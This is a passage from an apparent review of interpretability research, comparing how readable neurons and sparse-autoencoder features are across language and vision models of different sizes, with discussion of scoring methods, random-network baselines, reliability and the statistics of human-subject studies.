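The first three rows come from Lee and colleagues, and the rest from Choi and colleagues. For the Llama neurons, changing the simulator affected the scores much more than switching between the expert and the trained explainer. It moved them by more than 0.2, even though the neurons and descriptions stayed the same. A trained simulator may be better at predicting activations. But Choi and colleagues warn that it could also learn links between descriptions and activations that make no sense to a person, and the score would then no longer measure human understanding.

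The average score still fell with depth at first, from layer 1 to layer 11, but then rose again. The team found a similar pattern when it used the original GPT-4o-mini as the explainer, so training the explainer raised the scores without changing how they varied with depth. The difference from OpenAI's results could come from the subject model, the trained simulator or the choice of test excerpts. Choi and colleagues scored each description on 20 strongly activating excerpts and only five random ones, which gives much more weight to a neuron's strongest activations.

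In layers 14 to 18 and the last two layers, the distribution of scores had two peaks, so these layers seem to contain one group of neurons that is fairly easy to describe and another that is not. A lower average score in such a layer could mean that the hard group is larger, even if the neurons in the easy group are no harder to describe.

The score of the best description rose with the number of attempts, but the gains shrank and the curve levels off below a perfect score. Training the explainer raised this limit but didn't remove it. Human and automatic descriptions tended to score well or badly on the same neurons, which suggests that some neurons are hard for both people and models to describe. The team also found "bible" neurons that seemed well described but also responded to text with nothing biblical in it, and suggested superposition as a possible cause.

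The scores for GPT-2 XL and Llama-3.1-8B don't show whether the larger model's neurons are easier to understand, because almost everything about the two measurements differs. Llama-3.1-8B has about five times as many parameters, and its neurons scored far higher than the 0.15 that OpenAI reported for GPT-2 XL. A fair test of size would use the same explainer and simulator on several models from one family, and compare them layer by layer. The explainer might not need to be larger than the models it explains. When Choi and colleagues trained a copy of Llama-3.1-8B as an explainer, it described Llama-3.1-8B's neurons slightly better than the trained GPT-4o-mini did.

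## Dictionary features in small and large language models

A sparse autoencoder undoes some of the overlap that makes neurons hard to describe, so its dictionary features should give a better idea than neurons do of whether the concepts themselves become harder to understand as models grow.

Researchers have trained autoencoders on models ranging from a one-layer transformer to commercial systems such as Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4. The dictionary features these autoencoders learn are much easier to describe than neurons in both small and large models. It is far less clear whether the features become easier or harder to describe as models grow, because the dictionary usually changes along with the model and even untrained models can score well on the usual tests.

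### Anthropic's one-layer model

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. They trained autoencoders on its activations, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features, and looked most closely at a dictionary of 4,096.

Adam Jermyn, a member of the team, rated features and neurons without knowing which were which. Anthropic's earlier raters had seen only the text that most strongly activated a neuron, but Jermyn saw text from 11 evenly spaced ranges of activation strength and scored each range separately. A high score required a confident, specific hypothesis that fitted both the text and the unit's effect on the model's next-token predictions.

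One rater scored 412 activation ranges from 162 units. The median score for neurons was 0, which means he couldn't form a hypothesis about what they represented. The median for features was 12, and the team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. Features matched his hypotheses better when they were strongly active than when weakly active.

In automated tests, too, Claude's descriptions predicted activations on new text significantly better for features than for neurons. When Claude used the descriptions to predict which tokens a unit makes more likely to come next, it was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% by chance.

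These ratings cover only what the autoencoder captured. To estimate how much that was, the team replaced the layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and measured how much worse the model predicted text:

loss recovered = 1 − (rise in error with the reconstruction)/(rise in error with the activations set to zero)

The dictionary of 4,096 features recovered 79%. A dictionary of 131,072, trained with a weaker penalty on active features, recovered 94.5%. The team warned that the remainder may consist of a long tail of rare features, in which case each further gain would require more features than the last.

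### Claude 3 Sonnet

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. They took activations halfway through the model from the residual stream, the running total of the outputs of all earlier layers.

| | One-layer model | Claude 3 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | 512 MLP neurons | Residual stream at the middle layer |
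| Dictionary sizes | 512 to 131,072 | About 1, 4 and 34 million |
| Features that never became active in the team's check | 4% of the 4,096 | 2%, 35% and 65%, from smallest to largest |
| How much the dictionary captured | 79% of the layer's effect on prediction error, with 4,096 features | At least 65% of the variance in the activations |
| Comparison with neurons | One person rated 162 units | The team inspected 50 features and 50 neurons, and Claude 3 Opus scored 100 of each |

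Features again did much better than neurons, and most of those the team checked did not simply duplicate a neuron. For 82% of them, no neuron in any earlier layer had activations that correlated above 0.3 with the feature's.

Some of Sonnet's features were also more abstract than any in the one-layer model, which had many features for a particular token in a particular context, such as "the" in mathematical writing. One Sonnet feature responds to the names of functions that add numbers, including functions that do so only by calling another function that adds. Another responds to many kinds of error in computer code but not to misspelled English prose. The Golden Gate Bridge feature responds to descriptions of the bridge in several languages and to pictures of it, although the autoencoder learned from text alone.

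These examples show that a large model can have sophisticated concepts that people still recognise. But the team picked its main examples partly because they were easy to interpret, so they don't show what a typical feature is like.

Abstract features are also harder to check. Templeton and colleagues could measure whether a concept was present when its feature was active, but had more trouble measuring whether the feature was active whenever the concept was present, especially for more abstract features. They suspected that many features represent something narrower than their examples suggest. Descriptions of a large model's features could therefore seem more accurate than they are.

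The two studies can't show whether features become easier or harder to understand as models grow. Anthropic didn't disclose Sonnet's parameter count, the activations came from different parts of the models, and the team didn't repeat Jermyn's ratings on Sonnet. The 79% and 65% in the table's last column aren't comparable because they measure how much the dictionary captured in different ways. Both studies do show that features are easier to understand than neurons in the same model.

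### What a larger dictionary changes

Features also change when the dictionary grows and the subject model stays the same. In the one-layer model, the dictionary of 512 features had one for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits, while the dictionary of 4,096 had three. One responded mostly to letters and another mostly to digits. The third seemed to follow no rule until Bricken and colleagues noticed that it responds to base64 that encodes ordinary text. They call this feature splitting. Templeton and colleagues also found it in Sonnet, where a single San Francisco feature became two in the medium dictionary and eleven in the largest.

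Splitting can make features harder or easier to name. The third base64 feature looked meaningless at first, and a hurried rater might have given up on it. But small dictionaries also produce strange features, including one that responded to every word beginning with the separate token "P". Using the model's neurons for this seemed wasteful. In larger dictionaries, the feature split into several for "P" in different contexts, each of which affected the model's prediction differently.

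A larger dictionary also adds concepts that a smaller one misses altogether. Templeton and colleagues found earthquake features in Sonnet's two larger dictionaries but nothing similar in the smallest. They then looked for features for chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, and found that a concept's frequency in the training text largely determined whether a dictionary had a feature for it.

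A dictionary is more likely than not to include a concept if the concept's share of the text is above a cut-off slightly below 1/N, where N is the number of features that are ever active. The largest dictionary had about 12 million active features, so its cut-off was roughly one mention in 12 million tokens. By the same rule, finding a feature for something that appears once in a billion tokens would require about a billion active features.

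Even the largest dictionary left out many features. Sonnet can list all the London boroughs, but the team found features for only about 60% of them. The model could still represent a missing borough through a combination of broader features. The team thought the full set of features was probably orders of magnitude larger, and that finding every feature in every layer with current methods would take more computation than training Sonnet did.

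Any average taken over a dictionary's features mostly describes the model's more common concepts, which are probably also the ones people know best.

### Detection and fuzzing scores

Predicting a feature's activation on every token takes a lot of computation, and most of the activations are zero. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Gonçalo Paulo and colleagues at the research group EleutherAI introduced tests that need less computation, in which the model that scores a description only has to answer yes or no.

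In detection, the scorer reads the description and several snippets of text, then predicts which snippets activate the feature. Suppose 100 snippets activate it and 100 don't. If the scorer accepts 80 of the first group and wrongly accepts 30 of the second, it correctly rejects the other 70, so its score is (80 + 70)/200 = 0.75, compared with about 0.5 for guessing.

In fuzzing, each snippet has some words highlighted, and the scorer predicts whether those words activate the feature. If the description is "the tight end position in American football", highlighting "tight end" is correct and highlighting "about" is not.

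The same description can score high on fuzzing and low on detection. In Gemma 2 9B, a Google model with 9 billion parameters, one feature's description referred to verbs that link a subject to further information. The description scored 0.9 on fuzzing because the scorer recognised the highlighted verbs, but 0.43 on detection because such verbs also appear in many kinds of sentences that don't activate the feature.

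Paulo and colleagues tested Gemma and the similarly sized Llama 3.1 8B. The median scores were:

| Subject model and units | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, dictionary of 131,000 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Gemma 2 9B, dictionary of 16,000 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Gemma 2 9B, neurons | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, dictionary of 262,000, residual stream | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, dictionary of 262,000, MLP | 0.79 | 0.79 |
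| Llama 3.1 8B, neurons | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Autoencoder with random parameters | 0.55 | 0.54 |

Features score much higher than neurons in both models, even though the neuron rows include only the 32 most active neurons on each token. Neurons scored even lower when the team included the top 256.

The larger Gemma dictionary, eight times the size of the smaller one, scored slightly higher, by 0.03 or 0.04. Scores varied much more between individual features. The middle half of the fuzzing scores ran from 0.67 to 0.86 for the larger dictionary and from 0.63 to 0.83 for the smaller.

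Gemma's features scored lowest at the very start of the network and then stayed level. OpenAI had found that neurons in GPT-2 XL, by contrast, were easiest to describe in the early layers. If Gemma is typical, neuron scores may decline with depth more because of how later layers store their concepts than because of the concepts themselves.

Llama's higher scores are weak evidence about the effect of size, since the two models have almost the same number of parameters. The Llama autoencoders were also trained on the same text collection the team used for scoring, which could have raised their scores.

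Fuzzing scores had a correlation of 0.69 with people's ratings of how well descriptions fitted the text, and detection scores had a correlation of 0.59. That makes both tests useful, but a larger dictionary can make them easier. The snippets that don't activate a feature come from random text, and a random snippet rarely resembles the ones that do. For example, a feature might respond to the word "bank" only when it means the side of a river. If one snippet in 1,000 contains "bank", the chance that any of 100 random snippets does is

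1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.10

A description that says only "the word bank" would therefore not be penalized about nine times in ten. Paulo and colleagues point out that random snippets can't distinguish a feature for a word in one context from a feature for the word in general. They expect imprecision to grow as autoencoders get larger and their features more specific. This could explain some or all of the larger Gemma dictionary's lead.

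The tests can also make a feature look less readable than it is, because they cover only the text that activates it. Activating one Gemma feature has an easily described effect: the model produces words about reputation. But the text that activates the feature has no simple pattern, and its detection score was only 0.6. Paulo and colleagues argue that describing a feature by its inputs means approximating everything the model calculates up to that point. This could become harder as models become more capable, even if the feature's effects remain simple, so detection scores could fall without the concepts becoming strange.

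### Features of untrained transformers

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* is the most serious challenge to these scores. Thomas Heap and colleagues at the University of Bristol trained autoencoders on transformers that had learned nothing. Such transformers should score badly if the scores measure how well people can understand what a model has learned.

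The team used five Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and prepared five versions of each:

- the ordinary trained model
- the model as it was before training began
- a model with every parameter replaced by a random number, drawn to match the average and spread of the trained values
- the same, but keeping the trained embeddings, which are the vectors that represent each token at the input and output
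- a control, in which the trained model receives fresh random noise in place of each token's input vector, so that the same word never looks the same twice

For each autoencoder, Llama 3.1 70B described and scored 100 randomly chosen features. The score is the probability that Llama ranks a random correct example above a random incorrect one, so guessing would score 0.5.

In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the fuzzing scores of the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control stayed close to 0.5. The random versions scored lower than the trained ones in the smallest models, but the gap narrowed as the models grew. The pattern was similar for detection scores, for autoencoders trained on ten times as much text at two of the model sizes, and for dictionaries of several sizes in the 160-million-parameter model.

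Scores also rose with model size in the random versions, which is the most important result for the question of scale. A random model with 6.9 billion parameters has learned no more than one with 70 million, so better concepts can't explain its higher score. Heap and colleagues suspect that dictionary size explains the increase. They gave every autoencoder 64 features for each dimension of the residual stream, so the larger models had larger dictionaries, and more specific features may make the test easier. Larger dictionaries could also explain the increase in the trained models. Without the random models, researchers would have found that larger models have more readable features, and might well have attributed this to better concepts.

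The narrowing gap is also hard to interpret. It could mean that training does less to make features readable in larger models, but two rising scores will tend to converge anyway because neither can exceed 1.

#### Why random models score well

Features from the random models tended to respond to a single token, such as "trainers", "papers" or "small". These features are easy to describe because a random network still processes the same word in much the same way each time, and most words don't appear in most text.

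A short calculation shows how this sparse structure can survive. Suppose the input is x = Dz, where z is a long list of features that are mostly zero and D is a matrix whose columns give their directions. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives

Wx = W(Dz) = (WD)z

The output contains the same sparse features z, now along the directions in WD, so researchers can look for them with an autoencoder as before. Real layers also apply functions such as ReLU, so this explanation is incomplete. In small experiments, random two-layer networks with ReLU preserved the sparse structure and sometimes seemed to increase it. The team did not determine whether preserving or increasing sparsity matters more in transformers.

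#### What training adds

Heap and colleagues found a difference between trained and random models when they measured how many tokens a feature responds to. They calculated the share pᵢ of a feature's total activation that falls on each token i, and from these shares the entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

A feature that responds only to "papers" has an entropy of 0, while one that responds equally to eight different tokens has an entropy of 3.

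Entropy rose through the layers of trained models but stayed lower in the random ones. In the random versions of the largest model, features that responded to many tokens generally scored poorly, but some such features in the trained model matched their descriptions. These trained-model features are the most useful for judging how readable a model's learned concepts are, because the text alone can't easily account for them. An average over all features obscures them because it also includes single-token features.

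Earlier evidence also suggests that training matters. Bricken and colleagues shuffled the weights of their one-layer model and trained an autoencoder on the result. The autoencoder found many single-token features, but the researchers could make little sense of the rest. That result came from one very small model, and Heap and colleagues also found that the gap between trained and random models was widest at small sizes. They cite a study in which autoencoders recovered much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. But they argue that language is different, because a rare word usually has a distinct meaning, whereas a useful chess idea such as a knight fork need not be rare.

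Heap and colleagues claim only that a high average score isn't enough to show that autoencoders find something of interest in trained transformers. They tested a single family of models and one explainer, so the overlap might be smaller elsewhere. The random autoencoder in Paulo and colleagues' table doesn't answer this challenge, because the language model in that baseline was trained. Its low score shows only that training the autoencoder matters.

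### A test without descriptions

A feature can also score badly because nobody has found the right words for it. To avoid this problem, Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, showed people five snippets of text with certain words highlighted. Four activated the feature to a similar degree and the fifth didn't activate it at all. People had to pick the odd one out, and a random guess would be right 20% of the time.

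The researchers took the test themselves on 56 features from four layers of SmolLM2, a language model with 135 million parameters. They found the odd one out 65% of the time on average, and 78% of the time when the other snippets activated the feature most strongly. They scored above 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on one in seven.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet took the same test, and its scores for individual features had a rank correlation of 0.85 with people's scores. It usually did slightly worse than people. The researchers found this reassuring, because a language model that far outperformed people might be using patterns that people can't see.

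This test would be better than detection for comparing models of different sizes, because features can score well on it even when people can recognise their concepts but not easily describe them. So far it has covered only one small model. It would probably also be easy for single-token features, since four snippets with "papers" highlighted would give away the fifth. A random network could therefore also do well.

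### How much the scores vary by chance

Scores also depend on choices unrelated to the subject model. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) studied Pythia-160M and the 8-billion-parameter Apertus-8B, varying the source of the text, the random sample of examples, the model that wrote the descriptions, and the wording of the descriptions. Together these choices affected scores more than the design of the autoencoder did. On Pythia-160M, the random sample alone accounted for 59% of the variance in prediction scores, and the autoencoder's design for less than 7%.

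They measured reliability as the share of variance that comes from lasting differences between features:

reliability = (variance between features)/(variance between features + variance within a feature)

If the variance between features' scores is 0.01 and the variance between repeated scores of the same feature is 0.03, the reliability is 0.25. Reliability below 0.5 is considered poor.

When they drew new examples, the reliability of detection was 0.18 for Pythia and 0.07 for Apertus, and that of prediction scoring was slightly below zero. When they only reworded the descriptions, the reliability of detection rose to 0.82 and 0.93, but that of fuzzing was only 0.24 and 0.27. They concluded that detection is the most stable of the methods and that researchers shouldn't rely on fuzzing alone. The random-network study relied mainly on fuzzing, but its detection results agree with its fuzzing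 results.

Unreliable scores for single features matter less when comparing whole models, because many of the errors cancel in an average. On Pythia-160M, the average detection score ranged only from 0.655 to 0.688 across four collections of text. But the average prediction score ranged from 0.567 to 0.705, so two studies that used different text could report a difference of 0.14 between equally readable models.

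Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, measured the noise in an average directly. He ran a detection-style test five times on one autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B. The scores averaged 0.839 with a standard deviation of 0.004. For two single runs to differ reliably, the gap must be at least

2.78 × √2 × 0.004 ≈ 0.016

where 2.78 is the usual 95% multiplier for a standard deviation estimated from five runs.

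This covers only the noise from repeating the test. Chanin also trained four similar autoencoder designs three times each. On this test, the differences between designs were too small to separate from the variation between training runs and between snapshots of the same run. Researchers who train only one autoencoder per model size could therefore mistake variation between training runs for an effect of model size.

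Small samples add more noise. If feature scores vary as much as they did in Gemma's larger dictionary, their standard deviation is about 0.14. Heap and colleagues averaged scores over 100 features, so each average would have a standard error of about 0.014, and the difference between two averages would have a standard error of about 0.02. Differences of less than 0.04 could easily be due to chance.

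### Which comparisons across sizes are valid

More features and repeated runs can reduce noise, but they can't make two dictionaries equivalent. Researchers could give a small and a large model the same number of features, but the large model probably represents more concepts, so its dictionary would omit more of them or merge them into broader features. They could keep the number of features per dimension constant, as Heap and colleagues did, but this gives the large model a larger dictionary and perhaps an easier test. They could also enlarge each dictionary until it captures the same share of its model's activations. This seems the fairest choice if the test includes difficult near-misses as well as random snippets, though it could take a lot of computation for a large model.

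Without a match of this kind, a score must be reported with a measure of how much the dictionary captures. Heap and colleagues trained one autoencoder on Pythia-1B with only two features per dimension and four active at a time. It reconstructed the model's activations much less accurately than their standard autoencoders did, but its features got similar scores.

People may understand the same share of features in a small and a large model but follow less of what the large one does. Suppose they can understand 70% of the features in both, and the dictionary accounts for 90% of the layer's effect on predictions in the small model and 60% in the large one. If the features people understand matter as much as the others, people can follow about 0.7 × 0.9 = 63% of what the small model's layer does and 0.7 × 0.6 = 42% of what the large model's layer does.

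The features a dictionary misses may also matter most to this question. If large models learn concepts that people find strange, many of those concepts are likely to be rare, and Sonnet's dictionaries were most likely to miss rare concepts. Templeton and colleagues also suspected that features spread over several layers, which an autoencoder for one layer can't fully recover, become a bigger problem with scale. The average score could therefore stay steady while the part of the model that nobody can read grows.

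Comparisons within one model are more reliable than comparisons between models. The studies of Claude 3 Sonnet, Gemma and Llama each applied the same tests to features and neurons, and features were clearly easier to interpret every time. This is good evidence that many neurons in large models are hard to interpret because of how the models store their concepts. It doesn't show that the concepts are as familiar to people as those in small models.

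To find out whether dictionary features become easier or harder to understand as models grow, researchers would need to compare sizes within one model family. They would need autoencoders that capture similar shares of the activity in matching layers, an untrained version of the model at each size, and separate results for features that respond to more than one token. The random-network study comes closest, because it covers a hundred-fold range of sizes within one family and includes untrained versions. But it didn't equalise the share of activity that the dictionaries capture, and its average scores can't show whether the concepts that larger models learn are easier or harder to understand.

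## Dictionary features of six vision transformers tested on human subjects

Most comparisons of dictionary features across language models have changed the dictionary along with the model, and many have used a language model in place of people. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) improves on both points. In it, Julien Colin and three of his co-authors from the ResNet-50 and VGG16 experiments trained autoencoders on six vision transformers, five of them the same size, and tested the features on people.

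The features of four foundation models, which learn from broad data and serve many purposes, were harder to understand than those of an ordinary classifier of the same size. The team also found no significant correlation between a model's performance and how easy its features were to understand. The first result is better supported, because six models are too few to show that the two are unrelated.

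### Right answers by elimination

Colin's team had already noticed that people can pass the two-choice task without understanding the unit, for example by using the weak reference images to rule out one of the query images.

To measure the effect, the team repeated the task for ResNet-50 and ViT-B, two of the nine models in which Zimmermann and colleagues had found no benefit from scale. They replaced the strong reference images with photographs from the middle of each unit's ranking, which carry little information about that unit. People should have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B.

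The team subtracted these baselines from the original scores. This puts ResNet-50, which scored 83%, 23 points above its baseline and ViT-B, which scored 80%, about 26 points above its own, reversing their order. But the reversal depends on the method of correction. ResNet-50 could gain at most 40 points over its baseline and ViT-B 46.4, so as shares of the possible gain, their results are nearly equal, at 23/40 ≈ 0.58 and 26.4/46.4 ≈ 0.57. With either method, the three-point difference on the original task is weak evidence about which model is easier to understand.

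### Six models and their features

ViT-S and ViT-B learned from labelled images. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from images alone, and CLIP and SigLIP learned to match images with captions. ViT-S is half as wide as the other five, which gives it about a quarter as many parameters.

The team trained an autoencoder on the final activations of each model, using about 1.28 million ImageNet photographs. Each autoencoder keeps the 38 most active features on each image patch and sets the rest to zero, instead of using a penalty to limit active features. Each dictionary has ten features per activation dimension, or 3,840 for ViT-S and 7,680 for the others.

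To choose features that matter to a model's decisions, the team trained a simple classifier on top of each model and took one photograph from each of 559 broad ImageNet categories. For each photograph, they picked the three features that contributed most to the classifier's prediction, excluding any feature active on more than 10% of patches. That gave 1,677 trials per model. Some features were picked for several photographs, so the number of different features ranged from 545 for CLIP to 1,305 for ViT-B.

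Using the same photographs for every model means that the features do similar jobs. The scores also describe only features useful for sorting ImageNet photographs, and these features may not be typical of the dictionary. This could favour ViT-S and ViT-B, because they learned to sort labelled photographs.

About 440 people took part online. The team analysed roughly 13,400 answers from the 377 who passed the practice and attention checks.

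### Predicting where a feature is active

In both tasks, people see a synthetic image and nine photographs that all strongly activate the feature, along with a heatmap of each photograph. The heatmaps come from RISE, a method that hides random parts of an image and records how the feature's activation changes.

In the click task, people then see a new photograph and click where they expect the feature to be active. There are no weak images, so they can't work by elimination. To score the click, the team finds p, the share of the photograph's pixels whose heatmap value is no higher than at the clicked spot. They compare it with m, the same share for the heatmap's average value:

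score = 0.5 × p/m, if p is less than m

score = 0.5 + 0.5 × (p − m)/(1 − m), otherwise

Suppose a feature is active in a small area, and 70% of the pixels are at or below the average value, so m = 0.70. A click with p = 0.94 scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.24/0.30 = 0.90. A click with p = 0.35 scores 0.5 × 0.35/0.70 = 0.25. A click on a spot of average value always scores 0.5, which the team treats as chance.

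The first version of *Capability ≠ Interpretability* claimed that someone who clicks at random would also score 0.5 on average. That is true only when m = 0.5. A random click lands below the average value with probability m, where scores average 0.25, and above it with probability 1 − m, where they average 0.75. The expected score is therefore

0.25m + 0.75(1 − m) = 0.75 − 0.5m

or 0.40 when m = 0.70. Guessing earns less on features that are active in small areas. Models with such features turned out to score highest anyway, so a stricter correction for chance would probably widen the gaps between models.

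### Describing what a feature represents

In the description task, people write a short description of the feature and rate their confidence from 1 to 5. The team used about 300 features per model, spread evenly over the range of that model's click scores, and collected about 900 descriptions for each model.

They scored the descriptions for plausibility and agreement. For plausibility, they cropped the part of each of the nine photographs where the feature was most active and used a CLIP model to measure how well the description matched these crops. Plausibility scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.35, and descriptions paired with the wrong feature averaged 0.19. For agreement, they used a language model to measure how similar different people's descriptions of the same feature were.

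A plausible description fits the pictures but may not name what the feature responds to. For example, "stingray" would fit crops of a stingray's eyes quite well, even if the feature responds only to eyes.

Scoring with CLIP might also have favoured some models, especially since CLIP is one of the six. The team rescored all the descriptions with six other image-and-text models. ViT-B always came first among the five models of its size, and SigLIP always came last.

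### How the models scored

| Model | Click score | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence | ImageNet accuracy | Variance captured by the autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 0.803 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 | 78.2% | 71% |
| ViT-B | 0.860 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 | 78.9% | 72% |
| DINOv2 | 0.710 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 | 84.0% | 80% |
| DINOv3 | 0.796 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 | 83.9% | 82% |
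| CLIP | 0.797 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 | 78.2% | 73% |
| SigLIP | 0.714 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 | 80.0% | 90% |

The click, plausibility and agreement scores are medians. The accuracy figures come from a conference abstract on the same click data by Colin, Oliver and Serre, *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?*

ViT-B beat all four foundation models on all three measures. ViT-S also beat them, but its click score was less than a point above those of CLIP and DINOv3. Measured from the chance level of 0.19, SigLIP's plausibility score is about three-quarters of ViT-B's, though the plausibility gaps look tiny because the scale is narrow.

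The two tasks ranked the models similarly. Click scores correlated at 0.84 with plausibility and 0.82 with agreement. Because pointing and writing are quite different tasks, this similarity is evidence that the models really differ, although both tasks used the same features and heatmaps.

The size of ViT-B's lead depends partly on the method used to make the heatmaps. When the team rescored the same clicks with heatmaps from another method, ViT-B still came first, with 0.738, but its lead over DINOv3 (0.724) and CLIP (0.722) shrank from about six points to less than two. ViT-S fell behind both, with 0.692. DINOv2 and SigLIP remained well below the rest.

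The reported tests may also overstate statistical significance, because they treat answers from the same person as independent. *Does Human-Alignment Benefit Interpretability?* (Colin, Oliver and Serre, 2026) used the same click task but accounted for differences between participants and between images. Its median scores for DINOv2 and DINOv3 differed by seven points, which was not statistically significant.

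People's confidence was a poor guide to how well they understood a model's features. They were most confident about DINOv2, which came last for clicks and agreement and second to last for plausibility. This is a problem for studies that ask raters whether a unit makes sense. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), for example, people rated whether features were interpretable as "yes", "maybe" or "no". They rated features as more interpretable than neurons in every layer, which agrees with the results from language models, but the ratings measure only whether people thought they understood the features.

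### More features or more answers per feature

After a pilot with 80 neurons from DINOv2, Colin's team decided to spread the subjects' answers over as many features as possible. Zimmermann and colleagues had instead collected many answers for each of a few units.

The neurons scored 0.556 overall in the pilot. The team then simulated smaller studies by resampling the answers. With random sets of 10, 30 and 60 neurons, the standard deviation of the overall score was 0.029, 0.014 and 0.006. With all 80 neurons but only one answer per neuron, it was 0.038.

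These figures alone don't show that testing more neurons is better than collecting more answers per neuron, because the team judged each simulated study by how close it came to the score for the same 80 neurons, and a set of 60 contains three-quarters of them. Their better argument is that the 80 neurons are a sample from a much larger population. Asking more people about the same 80 can't show whether those 80 are unusual.

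A formula makes this clearer. If a study covers N features with T answers each, the variance of the average score is

B²/N + W²/(N × T)

where B is the spread between features and W is the noise in a single answer. The budget fixes N × T, so the only way to reduce the total is to raise N. The pilot's figures suggest that B is about 0.10 and W about 0.34. With 1,680 answers, 80 features with 21 answers each would give a standard error of

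√(0.10²/80 + 0.34²/1,680) ≈ 0.014

while 1,680 features with one answer each would give about 0.009. The cost is that one answer says almost nothing about a particular feature, so this design suits comparisons between models better than the study of single features.

### Which properties predicted readability

The team compared each model's scores with its performance on three tasks: classifying ImageNet photographs, labelling every pixel of a scene, and working out which patches belong to the same object.

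They also measured locality, or how concentrated a feature's activation is within an image. Their measure compares the sum of the heatmap's values with the square root of the sum of their squares:

locality = (√n − sum/root of summed squares)/(√n − 1)

Here n is the number of pixels. With four pixels, the values 1, 0, 0, 0 give a locality of 1, the values 1, 1, 0, 0 give about 0.59, and four equal values give 0.

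The last group of measures compares models with people. Some use an odd-one-out task, in which people see three images and pick the one least like the others. The images can show very different things, such as a buffalo, a spider and grass, or similar things, such as butterflies that look alike. Another measures how much a model relies on the parts of an image that people look at.

| Property of the model | Correlation with click score | With plausibility | With agreement |
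|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet accuracy | −0.48 | −0.60 | −0.48 |
| Labelling pixels | −0.54 | −0.77 | −0.69 |
| Grouping patches into objects | 0.12 | 0.09 | −0.12 |
| Locality | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.82 |
| Match with broad similarity judgements | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Match with fine-grained similarity judgements | −0.41 | −0.47 | −0.33 |
| Match with where people look | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.30 |

Only the correlations for locality and broad similarity were statistically significant. On a second set of broad similarity judgements, the correlations were 0.71, 0.60 and 0.60, and none was significant.

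The team concludes that capability and readability are largely independent. They think a model is easier to understand when its features are local and when it groups things into the same broad categories as people do.

### How little six models can show

With six models, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.81 in either direction to be significant at the 5% level. If the true correlation between accuracy and readability were −0.6, the result of a study this size would fail to reach significance about three times in four.

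The correlation of −0.48 across the six models has a rough 95% interval of −0.93 to 0.54. This interval comes from Fisher's method, which converts a correlation r to z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), with a standard error of 1/√(n − 3). Here z is −0.52 and its standard error is 0.58, so the interval for z runs from −1.66 to 0.61, which is then converted back to correlations. The data fit a strong trade-off between accuracy and readability, no relationship, or a moderate positive one. All six correlations for classification and pixel labelling are negative, so it seems too early to conclude that there is no relationship.

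The contrast between accuracy and broad similarity also depends on the choice of statistic. The paper calls its figures Spearman correlations, which compare only the models' ranks, but they appear to be Pearson correlations. With six models and no ties, a rank correlation is either exactly 1 or no higher than 0.94, so 0.99 is impossible. The Pearson correlation between the published accuracies and click scores is −0.48, but the rank correlation is about −0.75. For broad similarity, the rank correlation is about 0.77. By rank, accuracy predicts harder features about as well as broad similarity predicts easier ones, and neither result is significant.

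The paper reports 33 correlations between readability scores and properties of the models, so one or two would probably pass the 5% threshold by chance even if no property mattered. The correlation of 0.99 between locality and plausibility is strong enough to remain significant after correcting for the number of tests, but the correlations for broad similarity are not.

The team acknowledges that models with more local features might also happen to match broad human categories better, and that six models are too few to separate the two effects.

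The tests may favor local features. A feature for "indoors" could be easy to name but hard to click on, and a small crop might not show a room. The team partly addressed this by rescoring plausibility with whole photographs, and the supervised models still came first. However, people had seen the same heatmaps when they wrote their descriptions.

### Whether the autoencoders favoured some models

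The autoencoders had the same settings but captured from 71% (ViT-S) to 90% (SigLIP) of the variance in the models' activity. The team argues that these differences can't explain the ranking. ViT-S and ViT-B have almost identical shares of variance captured but click scores nearly six points apart, and the two DINO models have similar shares but scores about nine points apart.

These pairs show that reconstruction isn't the only influence, but it may still be one. Across the six models, the share of variance captured correlates with the click score at about −0.76. Ranking the models by plausibility almost exactly reverses their order by variance captured, with only the two DINO models out of place. Perhaps the activity that the supervised models' dictionaries miss is also the hardest to interpret, which would make those models look better than they are. Like the other patterns, this one rests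 on the same six models, so it is only a reason to repeat the comparison with better-matched autoencoders. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* accepted only autoencoders that left less than 15% of the variance unexplained. Of the six here, only SigLIP's would meet that standard.

Colin's team also trained a second autoencoder on each model from a different random start. The share of features with a close match in the second dictionary ranged from 50% for CLIP to 84% for DINOv2. When the team counted only these features, no model's click score changed by more than 3.3 points, and both supervised models still scored higher than the foundation models. Chance differences between training runs therefore seem unlikely to explain the gap.

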